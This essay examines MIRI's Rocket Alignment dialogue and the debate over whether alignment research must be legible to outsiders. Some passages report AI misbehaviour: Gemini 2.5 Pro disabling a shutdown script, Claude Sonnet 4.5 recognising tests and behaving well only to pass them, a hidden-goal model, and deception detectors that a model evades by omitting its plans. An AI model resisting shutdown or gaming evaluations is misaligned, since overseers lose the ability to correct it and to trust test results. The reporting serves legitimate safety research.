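A faster cannonball can reach the Moon. Ignoring the Moon's own gravity, a ball fired horizontally at about 11.1 kilometres per second follows a long ellipse and reaches the Moon's distance five days later, on the opposite side of the Earth from where it was fired. The Moon moves about 66 degrees around its orbit in that time, so the gunner must fire when the Moon is about 25 degrees below the horizon. Beth suspects that the right course may not involve pointing at the Moon at all, and for this route she is right.

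However, Alfonso's second plan is better than Beth allows. On an airless Earth that didn't spin, a ball fired straight up at 11.1 kilometres per second would also reach the Moon, provided the gunner aimed at where the Moon would be when the ball arrived. But Alfonso doesn't know how far ahead to aim, because that depends on how long the journey takes, which depends on how gravity weakens with distance. He could calculate it using the theory he thinks he doesn't need, or find it by firing repeatedly and correcting his aim after each miss.

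One reader observed that a craft already in orbit can reach the Moon by heading towards it as it comes over the horizon. This is roughly true, though the best moment is a few minutes before moonrise. But the craft has to be in orbit first, and Beth is trying to understand orbits.

### What the cannonball leaves out

After solving the cannonball problem, Beth would still have much to work out before she could get a rocket to the Moon. Unlike a cannonball, which gets all its speed at once, a rocket has to carry its fuel. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, about 93% of the rocket's starting weight must be fuel for it to gain 7.9 kilometres per second, even with no air in the way. The Moon has no air to slow a craft down, so one that falls from far away hits the surface at 2.4 kilometres per second or more. Engineers also need engines that don't explode, materials that survive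 the heat of re-entry, and a way to find the craft's position in space.

*An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, a LessWrong post, takes up this point. Its author agrees that Newtonian mechanics would be very useful for a first trip to the Moon, but thinks many other problems were at least as difficult as the theory. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* includes an AI model's rough estimates of the labour behind the American Moon landings. Early pioneers and theorists account for 250 to 350 person-years between 1903 and 1945, and NASA and the Apollo programme for 3.2 to 3.6 million. The count starts with the rocket equation, so it omits Newton and the invention of calculus. But even if theory took ten times as much labour as estimated, it would still be only about a thousandth of the total.

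These figures support both sides. If theory costs so little compared with engineering, a society that wants to reach the Moon should fund it early. But a theorist who has solved the cannonball problem may have done very little of the work needed to get there.

Another reader argued that the destination is harder to identify for AI than for rockets. Beth can see the Moon, so an exact theory of trajectories would give her much of what she needs. A theory of how an AI's behaviour develops would still leave open which goals the AI should have, and nobody can observe those the way Beth observes the Moon.

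Even Benson-Tilsen, who largely shares Beth's outlook, doubts that work like hers would be ready when people need it. Benson-Tilsen also used a Moon comparison, in which the travellers start with the technology of ancient Greece. In that comparison, most current research on AI systems is like making nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians "screwing around", which would eventually lead to calculus but would take an extremely long time.

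### The reader already knows that Beth is right

Beth is persuasive mainly because the reader has heard of Newton. When Alfonso asks what adding tiny vectors has to do with the Moon, the reader recognises calculus and knows the answer, which nobody in the story could know. Beth admits that the cannonball problem may not matter, and that researchers can only pick a tractable question that confuses them and hope to be less confused afterwards.

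Beth's defence seems less convincing if the conversation is about cooking. Imagine an institute whose members believe that nobody can reliably cook a good meal until someone discovers the mathematical laws of flavour. They study an ideal soup with one ingredient. When a chef asks how this will help in a kitchen, they reply, as Beth does, that the chef is drawing too straight a line between their current mathematics and its future use. The chef seems to have the better case, because we doubt that such laws exist and we know that people learn to cook by tasting. MIRI and its critics disagree about whether alignment is more like rocketry or more like cooking.

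Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, answered this kind of criticism in the discussion of the dialogue. He said Yudkowsky was using ideas readers already had to state where he thought people's understanding of alignment stood, not arguing that the comparison was accurate. Bensinger thought the story adds one more possibility to consider, and that people should then look for evidence about which possibility is real. A commenter had sided with the spaceplane designers, partly because that kind of work was familiar. Bensinger thought this was a mistake even for someone who doubted the analogy, because within the story the designers do need calculus.

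This is a good defence of the story, but it limits how MIRI's supporters can use it. If the dialogue only describes a possibility, reading it should make someone more confident in agent foundations only if they had missed that possibility. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a broader complaint about a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had expected evidence but found vague theoretical arguments illustrated with long parables and analogies. They were hardly neutral, since they were replying to people who had told them that their work would destroy the world, but their complaint about parables is fair.

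Readers reacted very differently to the dialogue. One said it was the first time they properly understood that MIRI studied tiling agents and decision theory because these topics expose gaps in basic theory, not because it expected future systems to fail in those particular ways. Another, who was just learning about MIRI at the time, was less convinced because real AI researchers seemed likely to be far more competent than the story's engineers. A third never realised that calculus didn't exist in the story, and found Beth's refusal to state the physics infuriating. These are only a few comments, but they suggest that even an explanation meant for outsiders can leave some of them confused or unconvinced.

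### Why not launch and see?

The commenter who sided with the spaceplane designers also thought Beth's theory could wait. Once the first rockets reached orbit but missed the Moon, the engineers could bring in mathematicians and have a rough model ready for the next launch. They could fit a curve to the relation between the Moon's position and the rocket's thrust, without a full theory of gravity. Bensinger doubted that basic research can be done on demand like this.

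Yudkowsky gives no reason in the dialogue why trial and error would fail. Beth wants to understand trajectories first because she expects this to take the most work, but in the story a rocket that misses the Moon is the only thing lost. One reader supplied a reason by writing extra lines in which Beth fears that the first rocket to fly very high and miss will destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. Another reader replied that an analogy only has to match in the respects it is used for, and that people had argued elsewhere that the first very powerful AI must be right first time. That is reasonable, but the case against trial and error then depends mostly on this separate argument. Without it, Alfonso could accept everything Beth says about trajectories and still prefer to launch.

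Yudkowsky tried to make the missing point with a real rocket, SpaceX's Starship, which blew up on its first full test flight in April 2023. He wrote on Twitter that anyone whose first prototype fails to reach orbit and land safely is not qualified to run a company building human-level AI, and that no other human is qualified either. Some readers objected that SpaceX could recover from a failure and learn from it. *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2*, a post about the misunderstanding, explained that Yudkowsky meant people would not be able to do a project like this if it had to succeed on the first attempt, and that he was not blaming SpaceX.

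A commenter under *The Rocket Alignment Problem Part 2* replied that the explosion was weak evidence even for this. SpaceX hadn't made a great effort to avoid a failure, so nobody learned how much more it would have cost to succeed the first time. An extra 10% would be manageable, but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem. A second commenter thought that cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% would take at least ten times the money and time. The first commenter answered that people were confusing having no second try at the final launch with having no opportunity to experiment beforehand.

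The Apollo program shows why the distinction matters. NASA could not have undone a fatal crash on the Moon, but it could experiment beforehand. It spent years practising nearly everything except the landing itself in test flights, and its first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded.

Experiments help only if tests at low power reveal what happens at high power, and the cannonball formula shows that this depends on the speeds tested. The curve of the Earth offsets a fraction of gravity equal to *v*²/*gR*. For a passenger jet at 0.25 kilometres per second, this is 0.1%. Engineers who tested only aircraft could collect data for a century and see no sign that orbits exist, and a curve that fitted their data perfectly could be useless at the orbital speed of 7.9 kilometres per second. But the fraction is already 6% at 2 kilometres per second and 26% at 4, so engineers who built steadily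 faster rockets would see them land further away than expected long before one reached orbit.

A reader who reviewed the dialogue in 2020 imagined the same dispute about AI. The sceptic proposes building systems slightly cleverer than people, behind security that only a far cleverer system could break, and learning from how they behave. MIRI's defender replies that there is no theoretical reason to expect an extremely clever system to behave like a slightly clever one. We have the theory to calculate how early the warning signs appear for rockets, but nobody can do the same calculation for AI, so neither side can use the rocket story to prove the other wrong.

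### Mistakes that make a rocket fly higher

Yudkowsky used rockets to make a separate point on the Bankless podcast in 2023. He granted that he must be wrong about something, but thought his mistakes were unlikely to make alignment easier. Someone building a rocket for the first time will get things wrong, he said, and it would be surprising if a mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel.

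Quintin Pope, a much more optimistic alignment researcher, objected that Yudkowsky's role in this comparison is that of an onlooker who predicts that the rocket will fail, not the engineer. A mistake in the onlooker's reasons for expecting failure makes success *more* likely, unlike a mistake in the engineer's design, which makes it less likely. Another commenter added that people who list the dangers of a new technology often overlook a solution, such as a better heat-resistant tile, and so are too pessimistic. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a rocket needs everything to go right, so it may still crash for a reason the onlooker didn't foresee. That may be so, but it is a claim about how hard the problem is, and the onlooker would still need to support it.

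Pope also thought that rockets were a poor model for machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some neural networks, or double a network's size, and the network usually still works. Similar changes would destroy a rocket. This is good evidence that AI systems keep their abilities through large changes. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because a system can still work well while pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend.

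### The test that Beth accepts

Beth rejects Alfonso's demand for practical results, but she does demand precision. People bring her enormous flowcharts of the gears and rudders they want in a rocket. When she explains why a rocket pointed at the Moon may not arrive there, they reply that theirs won't have that problem. Their ideas are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. Beth wants ideas precise enough that one person can say what a design would do in some situation, a second can show that it would do something else, and the first can admit the mistake and look for a fix. She uses mathematics for this reason, and she doesn't expect it to make anyone certain about a real rocket. She would settle for a sketch of how a simplified rocket moves, as long as its author can't keep claiming to have meant something different.

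Beth thinks a proposal that merely seems as if it might work has roughly no chance of reaching the Moon, while one that seems sure to work in good conditions might deserve 85% confidence. This standard is probably too harsh, since engineers have built plenty of things that worked before anyone could explain them. Still, Beth asks for much of what a good reviewer asks for. She wants other people to be able to follow an idea and check it, and objects only to judging it by its immediate use.

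The story supports MIRI's advice to ignore practical payoff much better than it supports working in private. Beth wants to build up a body of "collective knowledge", which requires other people to see her work. A small closed group can correct its members' mistakes, but fewer people are looking for them.

A precise theorem about an ideal cannonball can also be correct and still fail to describe the real sky. The Moon's orbit provides a test. If gravity were as strong at the Moon's distance as it is on the ground, the Moon would have to circle the Earth in about 11 hours to stay in its orbit. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, scaling up the cannonball's 84-minute orbit gives the Moon a period of about 27.5 days, close to the real figure of 27.3. Alfonso could check this by watching the Moon for a month, which would give him a reason to take cannonballs seriously before anyone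 launched a rocket. A theory of agents needs some observation that could give a sceptical machine-learning researcher a similar reason to take it seriously.

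## The case that illegibility protects weak ideas

MIRI's critics worry that if only insiders can judge a group's work, the group can be wrong for years without anyone finding out, and its own members are the least likely to notice. The critics rarely accuse MIRI's researchers of carelessness or bad faith.

### How a weak idea can last

A mistake is more likely to go unnoticed when few people can check for it. Suppose a paper contains a mistake that each competent reader has a 5% chance of noticing. If ten people read it independently, there is a 60% chance that all of them miss it. With a hundred readers, the chance is under 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and a small group may do worse because its members don't read independently. They learned the subject from one another, and many joined because the group's assumptions already seemed right to them.

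Open publication can also be slow to expose mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw, which he could do only because he could read the proof.

Insiders may also skip explaining their ideas in writing, even though doing so is a useful check whether or not anyone reads the result. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), in the discussion of *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, observed that writing a clear explanation is often unpleasant because researchers who felt they understood everything may discover that they don't. Another commenter had promised to write up an idea from a MIRI workshop on decision theory they had attended. They could describe it at a party but got completely lost trying to put it on paper, and thought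 that much of what MIRI knew was folklore like this. While such an idea exists only in conversation, nobody can tell whether it is flawed or just hard to write down.

When outsiders object to difficult and unfamiliar work, insiders can answer that the outsiders haven't understood it, which is often true. But insiders can give the same answer whether the objection is right or wrong, so they may stop learning from objections. They count people who come to agree as having understood, and assume that everyone else needs more time.

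Funders who can't judge the results have to judge the researchers instead, or rely on someone who vouches for them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, more than seven times its previous grant. A commenter, Dunja, complained under Cotton-Barratt's post that the published explanation was extremely brief and relied on one anonymous expert's high opinion of the logical induction paper. Dunja asked for the reasoning, but the funder replied that it didn't have permission to share it, so outsiders couldn't see why the expert found the work convincing.

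Trusting researchers is sometimes reasonable. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, argued in the same discussion that evaluations are unreliable in a field without a paradigm, and that researchers who must keep proving their usefulness to funders will avoid the unlikely ideas that produce most of the value. Secure funding might waste more years in the typical case but also produce more breakthroughs. This is a good reason to support many groups with different backgrounds, which Salamon also favoured, but funders still need another way to choose the groups.

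None of this shows that MIRI's ideas were weak, since good ideas can go unexamined in the same way and never be recognized as good.

### What donors concluded in 2016

In autumn 2016 MIRI asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for $750,000. Reviewers for Open Philanthropy had recently been unimpressed by several of MIRI's papers. Gregory Lewis, commenting on the appeal, was worried by the reviews and also by MIRI's response, because it implied that even experts were unlikely to appreciate the work without a long exchange with MIRI. He wrote that the assurance that experts would be persuaded if they gave it the time was not a "promissory note" that easily justified an organisation with a turnover of $2 million a year. He thought MIRI seemed "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" when it blamed the poor reviews on the reviewers' lack of understanding.

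Lewis wanted experts to be able to see the value of the work. The signs he would accept were good papers, respect from others in the field, and dealings with industry. These would show that MIRI's intuitions had some basis, and they were also the most plausible way for its ideas to affect AI.

Bensinger answered that being outside universities and companies let MIRI do research that neither academic careers nor profits reward, so it made no sense to recreate the pressure to publish. Soares added that the proofs in the least impressive-looking papers were easy (one took less than a week), and that the hard part had been working out what to prove. These replies explain why a good group might look bad by Lewis's measures, but they don't give donors better measures.

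Soares also accepted much of the blame. He had assumed that people understood him, and he discovered how many misunderstandings there were only when Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy wrote down his own understanding of MIRI's views. Some of the doubts about MIRI therefore did involve misunderstandings.

Lewis bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not rate MIRI's research more favourably. He lost, and took this as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. If the 2017 grant settled the bet, as seems likely, Lewis changed his mind because of an expert assessment that he couldn't read.

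Cotton-Barratt asked for less than Lewis, since he mainly wanted to be able to follow MIRI's reasons. He had talked with its researchers for about three years and still couldn't fully follow some of their choices. This made him less confident that their ideas were both natural and correct, because such ideas are usually easier to explain. He thought Open Philanthropy was more sceptical and took the view that if MIRI couldn't clearly express the value of its work, "maybe there is not so much to it". Cotton-Barratt was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt and decided to donate.

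A failed explanation is weaker evidence against a research programme if good early research is often hard to explain. Suppose a donor thinks a programme has a 50% chance of being sound, and that researchers fail to explain unsound programmes 90% of the time. If they fail to explain sound programmes only 30% of the time, a failed explanation should lower the donor's confidence from 50% to 25%. If they fail to explain sound programmes 80% of the time, the donor's confidence should fall only to 47%.

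Cotton-Barratt had some evidence that good ideas could be very hard to explain. He had once thought decision theory was largely irrelevant to AI safety, and people at MIRI repeatedly failed to change his mind before succeeding more than a year later. He took this as good evidence that they sometimes had correct intuitions they couldn't yet communicate. It may be, but a mistaken group that is persuasive and patient will also win people over eventually. The example would be stronger if decision theory had since solved a problem that Cotton-Barratt could recognise without MIRI's help.

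Salamon and Cotton-Barratt agreed that researchers should put a lot of effort into explaining their existing work. Salamon was more doubtful about choosing topics because they will be easy to explain, since this can rule out the most valuable questions. She guessed that MIRI spent about half its research effort on clarity. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this was still too little, or that MIRI spent it badly. In his view, MIRI sometimes tried to persuade readers that its approach was right when it should have shown them where the work might not apply. He thought that if an assumption really rested on a "slightly incoherent intuition", MIRI should say so and let others decide whether to try to repair it. MIRI could do this without changing its research or trying to satisfy any conference.

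### Researchers don't get to choose what works

In 2022 Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, who was finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, made a broader criticism in a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety". They argued that a research community that needs to solve a problem has to use the paradigm that works, even if it prefers a more elegant one.

Hendrycks and Woodside's main example was image recognition. In the 1980s researchers treated vision largely as applied mathematics, using geometry, probability and optimisation. By the end of the 1990s they had mostly completed the geometric analysis, but computers still couldn't reliably recognise what was in an ordinary photograph. The big advances came from systems that learned from examples, above all neural networks after 2012. Such a network starts with arbitrary internal settings, predicts what is in a labelled photograph,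 and adjusts the settings to make the right answer more likely. After millions of adjustments it can recognise objects in new photographs, although nobody has given it a theory of shape. Hendrycks and Woodside said that many earlier techniques now have almost no influence.

They called the mistake "overtheorizing". Someone who starts building a mail-delivery robot by studying differential geometry is solving a problem they don't need to solve. They thought researchers had made the same mistake with old-fashioned AI based on symbols and handwritten rules. They expected theory to be even less useful for modern neural networks, because researchers often can't explain why a technique worked, even in hindsight, and running an experiment is usually quicker than predicting its result.

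Shared tests helped settle the matter in computer vision. A researcher who disliked neural networks could still see that they labeled more photographs correctly. If each school had judged itself by the depth of its own mathematics, the geometric school could have kept believing it was ahead. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted researchers to begin work on a new problem by defining a good metric, so that others could check for progress and compare methods.

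They also wanted others to see that safety research was valuable by the standards of machine learning. Among other practices, they recommended copying the field's requirement that researchers convince anonymous reviewers that their work matters. They thought this was especially important in the first five years of a career, because computer scientists rarely criticise one another's work openly.

The vision example is a limited guide to alignment because people can check a photograph's label by looking at the photograph, but they can't always tell what an AI system is pursuing from its behaviour. Neural networks' success at recognising images also fits MIRI's fear that people will build powerful AI without knowing how to aim it.

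Hendrycks and Woodside's principle also applies to people who prefer experiments. If alignment turns out to need a theory, machine-learning researchers can't do without one just because they are better at benchmarks. Failed theorising in vision should make people more suspicious of theory in a neighbouring subject, but it doesn't settle which method the new problem requires.

Hendrycks and Woodside described new machine learning methods as "tsunamis" that wash away most of what came before, and thought that someone working on AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique still useful in 2022. A theorist could cite this in favor of theorems, which don't go out of date in this way, although they can become irrelevant. Hendrycks and Woodside instead concluded that researchers should build things likely to survive the next wave, such as datasets and a larger community of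 safety researchers.

Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged flaws in how machine learning researchers judge work. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference split the reviewing committee in two and gave both halves the same tenth of the submissions. Of the papers that one half accepted, the other rejected 57%. Random choices would have given 77.5%, so the result was closer to chance than to full agreement. Hendrycks and Woodside added that reviewers reward needless complexity, and that researchers sometimes report a record on one measure while doing worse on another, or leave out a dataset where their method performs badly.

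They still preferred this system to the alternatives, and compared it to democracy. Their final test was time, which removes ideas that reviewers wrongly admired. But this test is slow, and it works only on ideas that other people can see and try to use. Their argument implies that a large field can't be built around work whose progress only a few people can recognise. It doesn't imply that nobody should work on theory, since they meant their approach to complement existing ones, not replace them.

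### Tests for research that aims at understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, makes a similar case from within interpretability, a field that aims to understand what happens inside trained AI systems. Neel Nanda's team at the company had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It gave up that goal partly because progress had been disappointing and partly because the team had found it "easy to fool ourselves".

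The team's own example was the sparse autoencoder. At any moment, the activity inside a language model is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild this list from a small number of recurring patterns, and researchers hope that each pattern stands for a recognisable concept. The team spent much of 2024 on the method, measuring progress by how closely the patterns reproduced the original activity. Some new designs scored better, but nobody knew what error was small enough, or what a lower error would allow anyone to do.

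The researchers learned more when they tested what the tool was good for. They had predicted that a classifier built from these patterns would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but this was mostly false. The patterns were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about, but the team decided that this didn't justify the effort the field was putting in.

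A demand for numbers wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because the team had numbers from the start. It lacked a result that could show whether those numbers mattered. The team now recommends that researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a "proxy task", something they can test today that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good enough if succeeding at it would make the researchers more confident that they were getting closer to the goal.

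These tasks don't have to be benchmarks. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A prediction can also be enough. Researchers investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving mathematics problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If so, a clearer instruction should remove the behaviour. When the researchers told the model that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

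Google DeepMind therefore mainly wants researchers to make their ideas legible by exposing them to results that could prove them wrong. It doesn't ask them to beat a leaderboard or win over conference reviewers, so a deconfusion researcher could accept much of the advice while ignoring the tastes of machine learning researchers.

The timetable is harder to accept. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a new direction is promising. Researchers who have found no proxy task by then can extend the period, but the team advises against extending it more than once. It allows longer periods where experiments are slow. Even so, MIRI worked on uncertainty about mathematics for years before it found logical induction, and a strict version of this rule would probably have ended that work early.

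Hendrycks, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He said the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture", and named Chris Olah, a pioneer of the approach, as an example. If he was right, trust in admired people may protect a weak programme even when its work is legible to outsiders. Interpretability researchers published their methods, and machine-learning researchers could follow them.

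### When the test is wrong

People can also game a measurable task, or succeed at it for a reason unrelated to the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model's reasoning contains an explicit plan to lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a set of such cases and still miss every lie from a model that leaves such plans out of its reasoning.

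Something like this happened when Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test, then subtracted that pattern while the model ran. This partly suppressed the recognition, and the measured rate rose to about 8%.

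Both sides can use this example. A standard test gave a perfect score that meant almost nothing, as MIRI's supporters would expect. But researchers found the problem and partly corrected it by experimenting on a real model, using a very simple method that sparse autoencoders couldn't beat. Interpreting the result took some care because the subtraction could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts that it did. People had also discussed the idea that an AI might behave differently under test for years before models clearly did so in 2025, so at least one useful concept came before anyone could measure it.

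Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep looking for ways in which a proxy task could diverge from the real goal, and to replace the task when it does. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports the approach, still sees this divergence as the main risk and warns that it becomes more likely the harder researchers optimise a task. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, also from 2026, is more hostile, arguing that researchers can't pursue understanding and measured results side by side because the measured results end up taking priority. Deciding whether a task has drifted also requires a clear idea of the goal, which no score can supply. This is probably the best reply that a defender of deconfusion can make, because it shows that the critics' own method needs conceptual work.

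Measurable tasks may also leave out the most dangerous cases, because the systems that would show them don't exist yet. Google DeepMind concedes that the best available tasks are extremely limited for some problems, such as detecting deception in a model that reasons in internal numbers instead of words. It thinks researchers should usually wait until such models are available. This makes sense if the first truly dangerous systems resemble today's language models, as the team expects, and if people have time to study them. Someone who expects neither has to start before then, but has no good test for their ideas and is as capable of self-deception as anyone else.

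Richard Ngo objected in the comments that choosing research by its expected payoff leads people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right, since rare discoveries can matter a great deal even if most useful work is modest. The team thinks that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but its members disagree about how much.

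Jack Lindsey led the work on Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. His team starts with an interesting question and tries whatever seems promising until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking the answer at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. Google DeepMind considers his team unusually successful at this kind of exploration but doubts that many other researchers should give themselves as much freedom.

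## Positions between the two: legible later, or to other audiences

MIRI's critics want outsiders to be able to judge alignment research, but those outsiders don't have to be machine-learning researchers, and the person who has an idea doesn't have to be the one who explains it. Several writers have therefore accepted part of each side's case and proposed a different audience or explainer.

### Explaining a problem before anyone can solve it

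Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, sorted problems by whether company leaders and government policymakers understand them. Dai assumed that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI while a problem they understand looks unsolved, but may well deploy one with a serious problem they don't understand. Solving the understood problems would then remove their reasons to wait, bringing deployment forward and leaving less time to solve the others.

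Suppose an AI has two unsolved problems. Leaders understand the first, which will take three years to solve, but not the second, which will take six. They wait three years and deploy the AI with the second problem unsolved. If more researchers work on the first problem and solve it in two years, leaders deploy the AI a year sooner, still with the second problem. If someone instead explains the second problem well enough for leaders to take it seriously, they wait six years and deploy an AI with neither problem.

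On these assumptions, getting leaders to understand an obscure problem is almost as good as solving it. Dai thought this was more useful than working directly on a solution, because a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem it doesn't recognise. Once leaders understand a problem, solving it starts to bring deployment closer. Dai wanted researchers to notice when this happens and move on to problems that are still obscure.

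One reader called the premise about leaders "the halt assumption" and doubted it, because alignment was already a well-known unsolved problem and companies hadn't stopped. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

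If competition will make the leaders in the example deploy after two years regardless of what they know, extra work that solves the first problem by then does only good, because it leaves one unsolved problem instead of two. In that case, explaining the second problem achieves little unless somebody also solves it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had recently joined Anthropic, which had made Dai uneasy and prompted the argument. A reader pointed out that Anthropic would hardly delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so Carlsmith could improve that document without bringing the model's release forward. Dai replied that the argument still holds for any problem that does delay deployment, such as an AI that expresses a desire to exterminate humanity or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. The argument then applies to fewer problems,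 and much alignment research, like Carlsmith's work on the document, probably falls outside it.

Another reader distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai compared the case to research that makes AI more powerful, which also does harm only if someone deploys the result too early. But solving a safety problem removes one of the dangers of early deployment, whereas more powerful AI creates those dangers.

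Dai also discussed an objection from Paul Christiano, who originated reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers people prefer. Christiano argued that researchers have to learn to align current models before they can handle harder cases, so working on an understood problem may be the only way to make progress on an obscure one. Dai questioned how much progress on obscure problems depends on this earlier work, and suggested looking for problems even more obscure than the ones Christiano had in mind.

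People who accept Dai's logic can still disagree about whether obscure problems stay obscure. One reader traced the reasoning to a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, which the reader understood as advice to work on problems that AI companies don't yet see but will see by the time the problems matter. If stronger systems will make a problem obvious to everyone, researchers should prepare a solution instead of trying to persuade people. The reader thought Dai was much more pessimistic about philosophical problems, which may never become obvious in this way.

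### Which problems are obscure?

Many readers asked for an example. Dai had deliberately left examples out, expecting most people to misunderstand a real one or deny that it was a problem. This answer is consistent, but someone with a bad idea could give the same answer. The reader who questioned the halt assumption suspected that many obscure problems "will have been neglected for good reason", and worried that Dai's advice would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work.

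On 9 November Dai published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list taken from years of posts and comments. It includes the problems that human morality often grows out of competition for status, with frightening results, that the power AI gives people may corrupt them, and that an AI may manipulate people without anyone intending it to. Dai thought some of the problems had become better understood, perhaps partly because of these posts. The argument depends on such work delaying deployments, but Dai named no deployment that anyone had delayed because of the posts.

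The sceptical reader had also asked why most philosophical problems couldn't wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction. Dai answered by referring to the problem about morality, and the reader agreed that building a correctable AI doesn't settle who gets to correct it. This short exchange made an obscure problem clearer to one person.

Dai still felt somewhat hopeless about getting the whole list across. Future AI advisers might understand it, but they would need to be good at philosophy, and Dai thought few people recognised the importance of that either. An easier approach was to convince leaders that there are probably serious problems they can't see. But leaders who accept this have no obvious way of knowing when to go ahead. Dai preferred stopping AI development, searching patiently for problems, and resuming once people seemed to have found all the most important ones.

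Dai was writing about the legibility of problems to people who decide whether to deploy an AI, whereas MIRI was defending a way of doing research and chose not to tailor it to machine-learning researchers. A minister doesn't need to follow a page of logic to understand that nobody knows how to aim an AI at a goal, and a machine-learning researcher may follow the logic yet see no reason to delay deployment. Dai's argument therefore has no bearing on whether a paper about decision theory should suit a machine-learning conference.

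It does count against MIRI's plan to distil its ideas later, because a clear statement of a problem can be useful long before anyone has a solution. It also gives deconfusion a more immediate purpose, since researchers must be able to state a problem before they can explain it to a minister. MIRI had already turned to public outreach by the time Dai wrote. Dai thought MIRI concentrated too much on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI, because if someone then announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no remaining reason to wait.

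### Finding other judges

Mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and philosophers already value definitions and proofs, so they might judge deconfusion research more fairly than machine-learning reviewers do. Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott discussed how to involve more such people in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023). They assumed the field was valuable and asked how to strengthen it.

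MacDermott asked whether agent foundations should keep its unusual form or become more like an ordinary academic field. He thought existing mathematical descriptions of agents were of little use against AI that pursues unwanted goals, but that few people had tried to find better ones. He hoped to get many people with different expertise working on the problem, and expected only a small fraction to discover something important. Ammann also favoured variety, because every theory leaves out some details and nobody knows in advance which ones matter for understanding agents, so it helps to compare theories that leave out different things.

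Gietelink Oldenziel put more weight on what he called "pockets of deep expertise", small groups that build up specialised knowledge over long periods. Outsiders usually can't follow their progress, and a group that has solved three parts of a problem but is stuck on the fourth may have nothing to show. He admitted that some people who claim such expertise are frauds and others are on the wrong track, so he wanted funders to bet on many different groups, as venture capitalists do. But venture capitalists learn which bets were good when companies make money or fail, and funders of alignment theory have no comparable signal.

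The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, have since tried to build an academic home for this research. They wrote in ILIAD (2025) that some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers consider academics slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. They saw substantial truth in many of these complaints. About 120 people attended the first conference in 2024, and ILIAD expected 150 to 200 at the third, in August 2026.

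The first conference led to nine published papers, which took more than eight months to appear. The organisers had assigned reviews to the authors at random, so even mathematically minded people often had to judge work outside their expertise.

In 2026, *An Alignment Journal* announced a more ambitious attempt, a peer-reviewed journal for work that needs more careful assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted by a machine-learning conference. The journal's rules nearly reverse the benchmark norm. A paper must make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim could be a theorem or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong, which is roughly the standard Beth wanted in the rocket story. Editors reject benchmark papers without review, but they welcome experiments that test a broader claim. They also want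 failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can explain the failure. The journal comes close to the venue Soares said AI lacked.

The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, but also Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, and Benjamin Van Roy, who studies reinforcement learning at Stanford and Google DeepMind. Scott Aaronson, who had complained in 2008 that theoretical computer science undervalued concepts, was among the first advisers. Another adviser, Jacob Tsimerman, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on safety at OpenAI. Their reputations don't depend on MIRI. But the journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it's too early to tell how good its papers will be.

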